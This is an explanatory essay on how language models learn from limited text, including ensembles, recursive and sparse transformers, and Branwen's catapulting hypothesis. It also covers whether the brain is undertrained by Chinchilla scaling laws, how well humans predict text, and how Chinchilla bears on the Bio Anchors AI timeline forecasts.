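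Training several models and averaging their predictions worked even better. The models in such an ensemble start from different random parameters and read the text in different orders, so they learn somewhat different patterns. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each reached a lower loss than the formula predicts for a single model of any size.

| Method, using 200 million tokens | Loss |
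|---|---|
| Best model with ordinary settings | 3.75 |
| One model with 300 million parameters, strong weight decay | 3.57 |
| One model of unlimited size (extrapolated) | 3.43 |
| One 300-million-parameter student of an eight-model ensemble | 3.36 |
| Eight models with 300 million parameters each | 3.32 |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size (extrapolated) | 3.17 |

To reach a loss of 3.17 with ordinary settings, a developer would need 5.17 times as much text. That figure is extrapolated to infinitely many models and to infinite model size. The best ensemble the researchers actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, matched ordinary training on 3.75 times as much text. Similar experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens suggest that the advantage stays about the same as the amount of text grows.

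In practice, the gain can be larger. The researchers further trained a finished model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematics. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained in the usual way on 73 billion tokens.

With a fixed amount of text and plenty of compute, a larger network learns more, as long as something keeps it from memorizing the text. The brain is in a similar situation, because a person's experience is limited to one lifetime but evolution could add synapses, although these use more energy. These results would therefore lead us to expect a brain to have far more synapses than a language model has parameters.

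They don't explain why a brain has $10^{14}$ synapses, though. According to the formula, the model with 1.4 billion parameters was already within 0.04 of the best loss a single model could reach on 200 million tokens, so making it 70,000 times larger, as large as a brain, would gain almost nothing. An ensemble uses extra parameters better, but its benefit also levels off. Either brains use their synapses in a way these networks don't use their parameters, or most synapses serve some purpose other than learning from words.

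Even a fivefold gain in data efficiency would make 200 million tokens only as useful as about a billion, or 1/15,000 of what Kimi K2 trained on.

Size also helped mainly during learning. The researchers used the eight-model ensemble, which had 2.4 billion parameters, to generate new text. They then trained a single model one eighth that size, with 300 million parameters, on a mix of the original and generated text. This student kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. More surprisingly, a student also outperformed a teacher of its own size, reaching about the loss that the formula predicts for a single model of unlimited size. A network may therefore need to be large to learn well from little text, but not to retain what it has learned.

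### Reused layers and sparse networks

A small network can also do more with scarce text if it uses more computation on each token. Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, trained models with 13 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 10 million to 100 million words. They changed the network's design instead of relying on extreme weight decay, and their ordinary transformers overfit beyond a certain size. As the models grew, grammar scores stopped improving fairly early, but scores on a test of the properties of everyday things kept rising when the models were trained on at least 50 million words.

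Their alternative was to pass each token through the same layer many times, which adds computation but almost no parameters. With 10 million words, a model with 27.6 million parameters did best when it used its layer 16 times. It averaged 46.2 on three tests, against 45.1 for the best ordinary transformer. With 100 million words, a model of this type with 404 million parameters had a better average than an ordinary one with 1.2 billion. The differences are small, but they show that some of the apparent benefit of size comes from computation. Brains also send signals repeatedly through the same circuits, so this may be part of how they learn from little data.

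Sparse networks, in which many connections are missing, make better use of repeated text. In *When Data Is Scarce*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) held a fixed share of each model's parameters at zero. During training, they periodically removed the weakest remaining connections and added new ones at random. They did 500 training runs, using 520 million to 2.6 billion different tokens and up to 16 passes over them.

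To describe the value of repetition, they used a formula from earlier research. If a model sees $U$ different tokens and then makes $R$ more passes through them, the result is as good as training once on

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

different tokens. The constant $R^{*}$ measures how long repetition stays useful. It was 4.4 for ordinary networks and 6.9 for networks with half their parameters at zero. After 16 passes, the text is worth 5.3 times its real length to an ordinary network and 7.1 times to a sparse one.

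In the formula, $D'$ can only rise with more passes, so it leaves out overfitting. The Stanford experiments showed that with ordinary weight decay, the loss eventually gets worse. The comparison between sparse and ordinary networks is probably more reliable than the exact multiples.

For a fixed amount of text, Wu and colleagues found the lowest loss with about half the parameters set to zero. Sparser networks could be trained to the same accuracy as ordinary ones with 8 to 10 times less compute. Brains are sparser still, with perhaps 6% of possible connections present in one part of the mouse brain, and they also lose and grow synapses throughout life. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, sparsity made repeated text about a third more valuable, which is again far too little to explain how people learn from so little data.

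### Branwen's hypothesis about oversized networks

Branwen proposes that people learn from so little because the brain is an enormously oversized network that trains on a small, varied set of experiences, with strong pressure against memorizing and a high learning rate, so that each step changes the parameters a lot. Most language models train on huge amounts of text, with smaller updates and weaker pressure against memorizing. Branwen rates the idea "unlikely".

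A small network learning a type of arithmetic problem soon memorizes the answers in its training data but gets nearly every new problem wrong. If training continues for long enough, the network sometimes switches to a general method that solves new problems as well, an effect called grokking. Weight decay, which shrinks parameters during training, makes this more likely because memorizing many answers takes large, precise parameters, while a general method can work with smaller ones.

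A high learning rate may have a similar effect by pushing the network out of a mediocre solution before it settles. Researchers call this catapulting. Branwen suggests alternating between high rates to find a new solution and low rates to refine it. The network has to be very large so that there is always a path from one solution to a better one. It would perform badly for most of its training and retain few details, then generalize unusually well.

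This would account for some odd differences between people and language models. GPT-3 can memorize a page of text after training on it once, which very few people can do after one reading, and adults forget most of their early childhood. Children also develop in spurts and make strange mistakes, much as a network's loss jumps each time the learning rate goes up. People with exceptional memories sometimes have trouble with abstraction. The psychologist Alexander Luria described a man who remembered almost everything but struggled to recognize faces because they kept changing. These cases are suggestive but anecdotal, and other explanations are easy to find.

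The full version of the idea calls for a dense network with more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly more than 100 trillion, trained on about 100 million words. Branwen recommends starting with much smaller tests:

- **Arithmetic.** Train models with different learning-rate schedules, then test them only on the hardest 0.1% of problems, such as sums with more digits than any in training. Average scores would hide the effect, because memorized shortcuts are enough for most problems. The hypothesis predicts that the new schedules give a steeper scaling law on the hard problems, even if the models are worse at first. Researchers could then look inside the network to check that it really does carry out addition.
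- **Images.** Train a small image classifier in the same way and see whether it resists adversarial examples, which are pictures with tiny changes designed to fool a network. Ordinary classifiers are easy to fool. According to Branwen, hardly any other theory predicts that an unusual learning-rate schedule would fix this in a small network.

The Stanford results support part of the hypothesis. Oversized networks learned more from scarce text once strong weight decay kept them from memorizing it. Branwen cites the results for this reason, along with NanoGPT Slowrun, which also trains large models with many passes over limited data. But Branwen expected weight decay to be too weak by itself and put more hope in high learning rates. In the Stanford experiments, weight decay was enough, and the larger models did best with a lower learning rate than the smaller ones. The researchers did not try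 alternating between high and low rates.

The networks Branwen has in mind are also far outside the tested range. Ten trillion parameters for 100 million words is about 77,000 parameters per token, compared with 7 in the largest Stanford model. Gains were already leveling off at that model's size, so the hypothesis depends on something new happening in much larger networks.

Testing it at full size would take relatively little compute because there is so little text. One pass through 100 million words with $10^{14}$ parameters takes about $8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, a quarter of the compute used to train GPT-3, and a hundred passes would take 25 times GPT-3's compute. Memory is a bigger obstacle. The parameters alone would fill 200 terabytes, and training needs several times that to keep track of the adjustments, so the network would have to run on thousands of chips.

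## The argument that the human brain is undertrained

An adult's brain has about $10^{14}$ synapses and has taken in very roughly a billion tokens of language, or one token for every 100,000 synapses. A compute-optimal transformer has about 20 tokens for every parameter, a ratio 2 million times as high. The 2022 comment went from this mismatch to a prediction about AI in two sentences. Written out, the argument has more steps:

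1. The brain has a very large number of parameters and learns from little data.
2. A learner like that is undertrained. With the same compute, a smaller network with more data would reach a lower loss.
3. The law behind this, which researchers measured on transformers, also applies to brains.
4. A lower loss on text means more of the abilities that people have.
5. Therefore an AI with far fewer parameters than the brain can match human performance if its training is compute-optimal.

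The comment assumes, without saying so, that the law applies to brains and that loss measures human ability. Most of the disagreement is about those two assumptions. The mismatch itself is hard to dispute. Even with only $10^{13}$ synapses and the upper bound of 3.65 billion tokens, a person would have 55,000 times too little text. If we add 100 billion tokens for everything the person has seen, a brain with $10^{14}$ synapses would still have about 20,000 times too little data.

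### What a lifetime of computation could train

Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's speed is $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. A 32-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so that person's brain has performed roughly $10^{24}$ FLOP. If a developer spends the same amount at 20 tokens per parameter, then

$$10^{24} = 6N \times 20N = 120N^2, \qquad N = \sqrt{\frac{10^{24}}{120}} \approx 9.1 \times 10^{10}.$$

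The result is a network with 91 billion parameters, trained on 1.8 trillion tokens. It has about 1/1,100 as many parameters as the brain has synapses. The best size grows only as the square root of compute, so Carlsmith's 10,000-fold range for the brain's speed, $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP per second, gives a 100-fold range of sizes, from 9 billion to 910 billion parameters.

A network with $10^{14}$ parameters could process only 1.7 billion tokens with the same compute, close to what a person takes in. On this accounting, the brain uses nearly all its compute for size rather than for more data. The constants fitted by Besiroglu and colleagues give a loss of 2.71 for that network and 1.96 for the one with 91 billion parameters. The difference is about 29 times the gap in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla, so a transformer with this size and this much data would certainly be undertrained.

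But the recommended network is almost the same as Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens with about 60% as much compute. By the formula, Chinchilla's loss is only 0.014 higher. If every step of the argument were sound, Chinchilla should have been far beyond human ability in 2022, but it scored well below human experts on MMLU. Later models of similar size do much better, partly because of better text and further training after the main run, which the 2022 law doesn't cover.

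The opposite approach is to keep the model as large as the brain and train it on enough text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with $10^{14}$ parameters needs $2 \times 10^{15}$ tokens and $1.2 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP, which is as much computation as the human brain performs in 1.2 million lifetimes.

A mixture-of-experts model would need less compute. One forum estimate imagines a model with 250 trillion parameters, about as many as the brain has synapses, that uses 1 in 32 of them for each token. The estimate starts from 40 tokens per parameter, the best ratio that Meta found for its dense Llama 3 models. It multiplies this by 6 because sparse models need more text per active parameter, and by 1.5 because the ratio seems to rise with compute. The result is about 350 tokens per active parameter:

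| | Dense network | Mixture-of-experts network |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 100 trillion | 250 trillion |
| Active parameters | 100 trillion | 8 trillion |
| Training tokens | 2,000 trillion | 2,700 trillion |
| Training compute | $1.2 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP | $1.3 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP |

The forum estimate gives the compute as $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, but $6ND$ comes to $1.3 \times 10^{29}$. Sparsity cuts the compute to about a ninth without reducing the need for text, and there isn't nearly enough natural text for either network. The estimate's author infers that brains must generate most of their own training data from a little outside experience. Thinking, rehearsing and dreaming can supply only part of the data needed. If between 1% and 10% of synapses are active at a time, a lifetime's computation would cover 17 billion to 170 billion tokens, which is still thousands of times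 too few.

### The loss of a network in the brain's position

The formula can also be applied directly to a network with $10^{14}$ parameters and $10^9$ tokens. Its loss above $E$ is

$$\frac{482.01}{(10^{14})^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{(10^{9})^{0.3658}} = 0.0065 + 1.0641 = 1.0706.$$

Nearly all of this comes from the shortage of text. In a compute-optimal network with the same loss, the size term would be $1.0706/1.951 = 0.549$ and the data term 0.522. Solving each for its own variable gives

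$$N = \left(\frac{482.01}{0.549}\right)^{1/0.3478} \approx 2.9 \times 10^{8}, \qquad D = \left(\frac{2085.43}{0.522}\right)^{1/0.3658} \approx 7.0 \times 10^{9}.$$

A network with 290 million parameters trained on 7 billion tokens would therefore do as well as one with 100 trillion parameters trained on 1 billion tokens. It would have about 1/340,000 of the parameters and take 1/49,000 of the compute to train. If the person has taken in only 300 million tokens, a network with about 80 million parameters is enough.

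These numbers are extrapolated far beyond the original experiments. According to the ranges Besiroglu and colleagues give, a brain-sized network has about 6,000 times as many parameters as the largest model tested, and a billion tokens is a fifth of what the shortest run used. The brain's ratio of tokens to parameters is also thousands of times below the lowest in the experiments. A real transformer of that size trained on a billion tokens would probably do even worse than the formula predicts, as the runs with the least text for their size did, and it would also overfit.

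The smaller network is about the size of GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 345 million parameters. It can write grammatical sentences but often contradicts itself within a few paragraphs, while an adult human can hold a job, follow a long argument and learn a new trade. Brains may get far more out of each token than transformers do, and so not follow this law. Or people may be about as bad at predicting text as the formula suggests, in which case text loss doesn't measure what makes them capable.

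### How well people predict the next token

The second explanation has some experimental support. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tested people on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages like those that GPT-2 learned from. In the first experiment, 60 people used a website that showed them part of a page, had them guess the next token, and revealed the right answer before asking for the next one.

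The players made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. Even GPT-Neo-125M, an open model with 125 million parameters, did better than every player. Practice seemed to help little, since seven people who each played for about five hours still scored between 26% and 32%.

Tokens are unfamiliar units, which may have held the players back. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap became much smaller. But the gap may also have shrunk because the filter removed many rare names, which models know better than people do.

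A correct guess is not the same as a low loss, since loss depends on the probability that the predictor gives to the right token. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so the second experiment used pairs. Each player saw a passage and two possible next tokens, one from the original text and one produced by GPT-2 small, and chose how likely each was to be the real one. Suppose a person gives token $x$ the probability $h(x)$ and the true token $y$ the probability $h(y)$. The answer reveals the ratio $r(x,y) = h(x)/h(y)$, and because all the probabilities add up to 1,

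$$h(y) = \frac{1}{\sum_x r(x,y)}.$$

The sum covers the whole vocabulary, but likely tokens contribute most of it, so the researchers could estimate it from a few comparisons with tokens drawn from GPT-2 small. From 1,640 answers by 54 people, they concluded that people had a higher loss than GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters.

This experiment is weaker than the first. Players could choose from only 11 probabilities, between 1% and 99%, and some found the scoring confusing. People are also bad at judging probabilities, which raises their measured loss even if they understand the text well.

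Shlegeris and colleagues also examined an earlier claim that people beat GPT-3, with a perplexity of 12 against 20.5. Perplexity is another way to express loss, and a perplexity of 12 means as much uncertainty as a choice among 12 equally likely words. The human figure came from a study in which people rated how natural sentences sounded. The researchers in that study fitted a curve to the ratings of some weak models and extended it far beyond their data, so the figure is not a measurement of human prediction. In a separate experiment with a podcast transcript, the combined guesses of 50 people were right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2, which is consistent with the results of the guessing game.

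People write better than GPT-2 but predict text worse. This is possible because a writer needs only one sensible way to continue a sentence, while a good predictor has to give the right probability to every way someone else might continue it. Predicting web pages also depends on knowing many names, brands and stock phrases. Branwen's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* lists the contrast among the unsolved puzzles about intelligence and suggests that people predict the more important tokens better. Average loss would not show this, because it gives every token equal weight.

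Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI on LessWrong, objected that the game doesn't measure the brain's ability to predict. A player has to read a screen, make a conscious choice and type it, whereas a model receives tokens directly and has trained on nothing else. The brain may be much better at predicting words unconsciously. Cannell thought measuring this would take a brain implant, and that for now people's skill at reading and writing is better evidence than the game. Another commenter replied that people accept that calculators are better at arithmetic even though calculators don't have to read the problems off a page.

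The reply is right about usefulness, but the objection matters for the argument about brains, because the law would describe the brain's internal loss, and the game can only put an upper limit on that loss.

If we take the results at face value, they fit the formula surprisingly well. GPT-Neo-125M trained on about 300 billion tokens, for which the formula predicts a loss of 2.69. This is slightly better than the 2.89 it predicts for a network with the brain's size and a person's amount of training data. Text prediction therefore gives no evidence that people learn by a better scaling law than transformers. If the results hold, the 2022 claim is also true, but in a way that hardly matters, because a model with 1/800,000 as many parameters as the brain has synapses already predicts text better than people yet can do very little of what they can.

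### Whether brains follow the same law

Replying to the 2022 comment, Shah said this was a reasonable way to revise a forecast. It applies a scaling law from AI to the brain, while the Bio Anchors forecasting model applies the brain's size to AI. Shah also gave what he called a major counterargument, that biological learning algorithms may be better than artificial ones, learn faster and so have better scaling laws.

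The brain could follow a formula of the same shape, with the same exponents, and still not be undertrained. The exponents determine how quickly parameters and data should grow together, but the best ratio between them also depends on the constants $A$ and $B$ and on what counts as one piece of data. Researchers count tokens, but if they counted passages of 1,000 tokens instead, the ideal number of data points per parameter would be 1,000 times smaller for the same network. Nobody knows the constants or the right unit for a brain.

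Suppose, then, that each token teaches a brain as much as some larger number of tokens teaches a transformer. The equivalent compute-optimal transformer depends heavily on that number:

| Transformer tokens that one human token is worth | Parameters of the equivalent transformer | Its training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 billion | 7 billion |
| 100 | 34 billion | 650 billion |
| 1,000 | 340 billion | 5.8 trillion |
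| 60,000 | 13 trillion | 190 trillion |
| 1.3 million | 100 trillion | 1,300 trillion |

The more efficiently people learn compared with transformers, the weaker the case for a small network. Kimi K2 trained on roughly 60,000 times more text than a 20-year-old has taken in. If people learn 60,000 times as efficiently as transformers, the brain is still undertrained, but correcting this would shrink it only about sevenfold. A transformer of that smaller size would need 12 times as much text as Kimi K2, although a network that learned as efficiently as a brain would need only 3 billion tokens. If people learn 1.3 million times as efficiently, the brain is already compute-optimal.

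In a comment on Nardo's post about Chinchilla and forecasts, Cannell argued that human brains prove much better data efficiency is possible, since people outperformed 2022's models on important language tasks with far less text. Cannell concluded that the transformer recipe would not scale to general intelligence, but this doesn't follow, because a model that uses data inefficiently can still succeed if it gets enough of it.

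Nardo drew a more hopeful lesson from the same comparison. If models are short of data rather than parameters, the brain shows that they have a lot of room to improve. A reader objected that researchers can know an improvement is possible without knowing how to make it, and that research can stall for years. The brain is good evidence that a learner can manage with much less text, but Nardo pointed out that biology offers no similar example of a learner managing with far fewer parameters, because the brain has more parameters than any model.

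The 2022 comment's proposal that more text might make people more intelligent could be tested. According to the formula, going from 1 billion to 2 billion tokens would help a brain-sized network as much as doubling both parameters and text would help its 0.29-billion-parameter equivalent. Someone who reads for three hours a day takes in about twice as many words by age 20 as someone who never reads. Heavy readers tend to have larger vocabularies and know more, but people who find reading easy also choose to read more. An experiment would therefore have to assign the reading at random, and it would have to continue for years.

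### Why evolution might build an oversized brain

Even if brains follow the same law, there is no reason to expect evolution to have made them compute-optimal. Doubling a network's size takes as much extra compute as doubling its training text. Shah suggested that evolution is more constrained by data, because a childhood twice as long makes a person much more likely to die before having children. A brain twice as large needs more energy, but that may be a smaller disadvantage. Natural selection would then favor brains that are larger than is compute-optimal for the amount of experience they get.

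This explanation seems right about the direction of the mismatch, but it probably can't account for the size. In the formula, doubling the training text of a network in the brain's position lowers its loss by 0.24, about 170 times as much as doubling its parameters, which lowers it by 0.0014. If natural selection had balanced these benefits against lost descendants, doubling a person's experience would have to reduce their descendants by about 170 times as much as doubling their brain. Even if a doubled childhood left someone with no descendants, a doubled brain could then reduce the number by only about 0.6%. The brain uses around a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and large heads make birth dangerous, so the true reduction must be higher.

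The same numbers also give a reason to doubt the argument. By the formula, a network with 200 billion parameters trained on the same billion tokens would have a loss only 0.05 higher than the one with $10^{14}$ parameters. If that were true of brains, a person could lose 499 of every 500 synapses before adulthood with little loss of ability, and natural selection should have removed most of them long ago. Since it hasn't, either the extra synapses do something useful that the formula doesn't capture, or the brain needs many synapses to do the work of one parameter, for example because neurons are noisy and sometimes die.

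Branwen describes the same difficulty in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, starting with GPT-3. If each synapse is worth many parameters, GPT-3 is less than 1/100,000 the size of the brain, yet the gap in knowledge and ability doesn't seem that large. If GPT-3 has even a thousandth of a person's ability, the brain looks very wasteful. Branwen's answer is that the excess size lets people generalize from little data. If so, the 2022 argument would be reversed, because a smaller network would lose the ability it was supposed to match.

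### Whether a larger network learns faster

Cannell accepts that the brain is too large for a lifetime's data by Chinchilla's standard, but rejects the conclusion that a smaller network would be enough. In Cannell's view, ability depends mostly on model size multiplied by training time, which is close to total compute. GPT-3 took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train, and Cannell estimates that a 30-year-old's brain has used about $10^{23}$. A smaller network can therefore reach the same abilities if it trains for longer. But the larger network will still learn more from the next new piece of data, and Cannell thinks that is mostly what intelligence means. Developers can also increase compute much more easily than find good new text.

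This objection is about the most demanding sense of matching human ability, which is learning new things as well as a person does. Two equally skilled networks could differ in how quickly they learn an unfamiliar task. The GPT-3 paper reported a similar difference among transformers, with larger models improving more when the prompt included examples of a task.

The fitted law supports a much weaker version. To reach a given loss, a network of unlimited size needs a fraction

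$$\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{-1/\beta} = 2.052^{-2.734} \approx 0.14$$

of the text that a compute-optimal one needs. Extra parameters can thus save at most about six sevenths of the text, and most of this saving comes early. To match a network in the brain's position, one with 10 billion parameters would need only 1.5 times as much text. The fivefold gain in the Stanford experiments, with stronger weight decay and ensembles of models, was also modest. People learn from tens of thousands of times less text than large models do, so size can't account for much of the gap unless very large networks behave in some new way. Branwen asks at what size larger networks stop learning more from each example, and why nobody already knows.

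Besides pointing to size, Cannell argues that most internet text is of low quality and that people learn in a much better order. They start with years of sights and sounds, which he thinks probably make later learning from words easier, then spend decades on a small, carefully chosen selection of human knowledge.

This explanation weakens the objection. If good data in a good order explains human learning, a smaller network could benefit from it too.

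Cannell advises developers to run a smaller model faster instead of building a larger one. A critic argued that no number of fast-thinking chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size of ours, could do science. By the same reasoning, a brain three times the size of a human's might do things that no group of fast human-sized minds could. Cannell responded that language accounts for most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees. It lets people learn from a compressed record of what earlier people found out, while a chimpanzee learns only from its own life. This record grows with the population.

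Comparing people with chimpanzees can't separate the effect of brain size from the effect of language, because human ancestors gained larger brains and language together. But if Cannell is right about language, much of the difference between the two species lies in what they learn from, and a network much smaller than the brain can train on the same material as people.

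## Forecasts that took the brain's size as the target

Shah's newsletter also discussed what Chinchilla meant for a well-known forecast that starts from the brain, usually called Bio Anchors. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) estimated how much compute it would take to train a model comparable to a human brain, then asked when someone could afford it. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, which would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra told the podcast AXRP (2021) that this means making economic growth ten times faster.

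### From the brain's speed to a model's size

Cotra began with Carlsmith's central estimate that the brain performs $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, then adjusted it for the difference between evolved brains and human engineering. Shah's summary of the forecast, in a comment on Cotra's post *Draft report on AI timelines*, lists the main considerations. Machines built by people tend to use 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as their evolved counterparts. But GPT-3 seemed more sophisticated than a bee, whose brain does somewhat less computation, and a useful AI wouldn't need every skill that helped human ancestors survive. Cotra weighed these considerations by intuition and multiplied the brain estimate by 10, which gave a model that would run at $10^{16}$ FLOP per second.

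Cotra made two more guesses to convert computing speed into a parameter count. Most networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass, and she thought that 0.1 to 10 passes per second would match human speech and reaction times. Multiplying the ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, and therefore $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ parameters. She chose about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, toward the high end, because developers would prefer models with fewer parameters, which need less data. Her central estimate was $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters, close to the best estimates of the number of synapses in the whole brain.

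### From size to data, compute and a date

Cotra assumed that a model with $N$ parameters needs

$$D = K N^{\alpha}$$

data points, where $K$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Many theoretical results suggest that $\alpha$ is 1, meaning that data should grow in proportion to size. The experiments by Kaplan and colleagues gave 0.37 or 0.74, depending on the measure, and an older study gave 1.39. Cotra settled on 0.8, with a wide margin of error. For $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters, the formula gives about $10^{13}$ data points, or one for every 30 parameters.

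A data point is not always a single token. A model that learns to predict text gets feedback after every token, but one that learns to run a research project might have to work for months before anyone can tell how well it did. Cotra called this delay the effective horizon length, $H$, and measured it in seconds of thinking at human speed. If the model runs at $F$ FLOP per second, training takes

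$$C = F \times H \times K N^{\alpha}.$$

With $H$ equal to one second, this is $10^{16} \times 10^{13} = 10^{29}$ FLOP. Cotra's own figures were about ten times higher. Shah suspected this was because she used whole probability distributions and he used only their medians.

She was least sure about the horizon, so she split it into three ranges. She also added three other ways of estimating the compute, and gave each a probability of being the cheapest route that works:

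| Basis of the estimate | Median training compute | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in one human lifetime, adjusted upward | $10^{28}$ FLOP | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of about half a minute | $10^{31}$ FLOP | 20% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | $3 \times 10^{33}$ FLOP | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of about nine hours | $3 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP | 30% |
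| Brain-sized network, horizon of about a year | $10^{38}$ FLOP | 15% |
| Computation in all animal brains over evolution | $10^{41}$ FLOP | 10% |
| None of these works | | 10% |

The genome estimate is the only one based on a network much smaller than the brain. It assumes just 750 million parameters, but training would still take a lot of compute because each parameter would take part in millions of operations per second and the horizon would be years long. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a network. She argued that if it were easy to get good results with so few parameters relative to computation, they would already be doing it to save money.

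These figures assume the algorithms of 2020. To get a date, Cotra projected three trends:

- Better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years.
- The price of computation would halve every two and a half years.
- Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double about every two years until it approached 1% of the economy of the largest country.

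The median year in which someone could afford the training run was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

### Why Chinchilla made the forecast later

Chinchilla's result showed how to train language models with less compute, and it implies that $\alpha$ should be 1. But when one reader entered the result into their own copy of the brain-sized part of the forecast, the median estimate of the compute required for transformative AI rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 300 times.

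The reader had changed $K$ as well as $\alpha$, and $K$ mattered much more. Under the original settings, a model with 1 trillion parameters would need about 160 billion data points, while the DeepMind projections call for 21.2 trillion tokens, 134 times as many. Raising the exponent from 0.8 to 1 adds another factor of $300^{0.2}$, or 3.1, when the model grows from 1 trillion to 300 trillion parameters. Together, the two changes raise the data requirement by a factor of about 420, close to the reader's result.

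The forecast became later because it holds the model's size fixed. With more data, a model of that size also performs better, but nothing in the calculation gives credit for this. The formula fitted by Besiroglu and colleagues shows how much the choice matters if each data point is one token and compute is $6ND$:

| | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Loss above $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
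| Original Bio Anchors settings | 300 trillion | 15 trillion | $2.7 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP | 0.036 |
| 20 tokens per parameter, same size | 300 trillion | 6,000 trillion | $1.1 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP | 0.008 |
| Compute-optimal, same loss | 5 trillion | 75 trillion | $2.2 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP | 0.036 |

If the model's size stays the same, Chinchilla increases the compute needed for training by a factor of 400. If the loss stays the same, training takes one twelfth of the compute, and the model has one sixtieth as many parameters. These numbers are rough extrapolations. The formula probably underestimates the loss for the original settings, which use only 0.05 tokens per parameter, so the reduction in compute at the same loss could be larger.

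In his summary of the Chinchilla paper, Shah wrote that the result gave anyone extrapolating from current progress a reason to expect advanced AI sooner. But in Bio Anchors, he wrote, changing only the data requirement would push the forecast date back. He wasn't sure whether to reduce the model size as well, because the reasoning behind the size estimate didn't seem to depend on Chinchilla.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who had posted the paper on LessWrong, thought Chinchilla should bring forward the actual arrival of transformative AI but delay the date forecast in Bio Anchors. Bio Anchors bases its date on when models will use enough compute to run, nostalgebraist explained, and doesn't account for how capable they become before then. This fairly describes the brain-sized estimates, but the forecast also has a separate term for better algorithms, which lowers the compute required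 every year.

The Chinchilla result belongs in the algorithm term of Cotra's forecast. According to the corrected formula, a compute-optimal model can reach Gopher's loss with about 2.3 times less compute than Gopher used. At the rate Cotra assumed, algorithms would take about three years to improve that much. Updating the data requirement without also updating the algorithm term leaves out this reduction in compute.

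Cotra addressed the Chinchilla result in 2022, when she moved her median forecast from about 2050 to 2040. Her method fixed the model's size and then worked out the data, so she took the result as a reason to expect a higher data requirement, but other changes outweighed it. She now thought that AI able to automate most AI research would be enough to set off rapid progress, and that it could probably learn to do this from tasks with short horizons. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly 10, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

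One reader objected that developers could still use the old training method, so finding a better one could only make the forecast date earlier. Another replied that this depends on what the forecast holds constant. If the target is the brain's size and the brain's training was roughly optimal, needing more data per parameter makes the date later, but if the target is a given loss, needing less compute to reach it makes the date earlier. Evolution probably didn't make the brain compute-optimal, so it is better to update on the compute needed to reach a given loss.

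### Forecasts that fix performance

*A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* describes a forecast that avoids the paradox. It sets its target by how much text a model must produce before a trained judge can tell it from human text, rather than by model size. Scaling laws then give the compute needed to reach that target, and Chinchilla simply lowers that amount.

If $E$ is the true limit of predictability, information theory implies that a model's loss above $E$ is the average evidence per token that an ideal judge gains about who wrote the text. The judge needs $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ units of evidence to reach odds of 100 to 1. That would take about 130 tokens if the model's loss is 0.036 above $E$, and about 580 if it is 0.008 above. Real judges would need more text.

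Epoch AI developed a similar approach, partly because Bio Anchors has so many adjustable inputs that its compute estimates span a very wide range. But fixing the level of performance leaves the number of tokens a judge needs very uncertain, because the standard error of $E$ in Epoch AI's fit is 0.03, nearly as large as the 0.036 in the example. Imitating human writing also differs from doing human work, and people predict text badly.

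### Yudkowsky's objection and the case for a bound

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole approach. The essay is an imagined conversation between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, and earlier forecasters who relied on biology. One is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that AI would match people by about 2010, when computers would be as powerful as a brain. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever people can.)

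Yudkowsky mainly argued that two systems can use the same resource in very different ways. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects a computer to become intelligent when it uses 20 watts. Similarly, the amount of computation the brain uses depends on the brain's algorithm and doesn't determine how much a different algorithm needs. Yudkowsky did not believe that anyone would build AGI by training a model with 300 trillion parameters on 10 trillion examples using methods like those of 2020. If AGI arrived as late as 2040, he expected it to come from a method that Cotra didn't know about.

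The objection also applies to the 2022 claim about small networks. If the brain's size doesn't determine what an algorithm needs, neither does the fact that the brain is undertrained.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, defended a more modest use of Cotra's forecast in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed that developers almost certainly wouldn't build transformative AI the way Cotra described. But he argued that if a crude, expensive method would work, someone will probably have found that method or a cheaper one by the time the crude one becomes affordable. A forecast based on the brain's size can therefore give a date by which transformative AI would be unsurprising, even if developers build it quite differently. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at 10% or more by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and two thirds by 2100.

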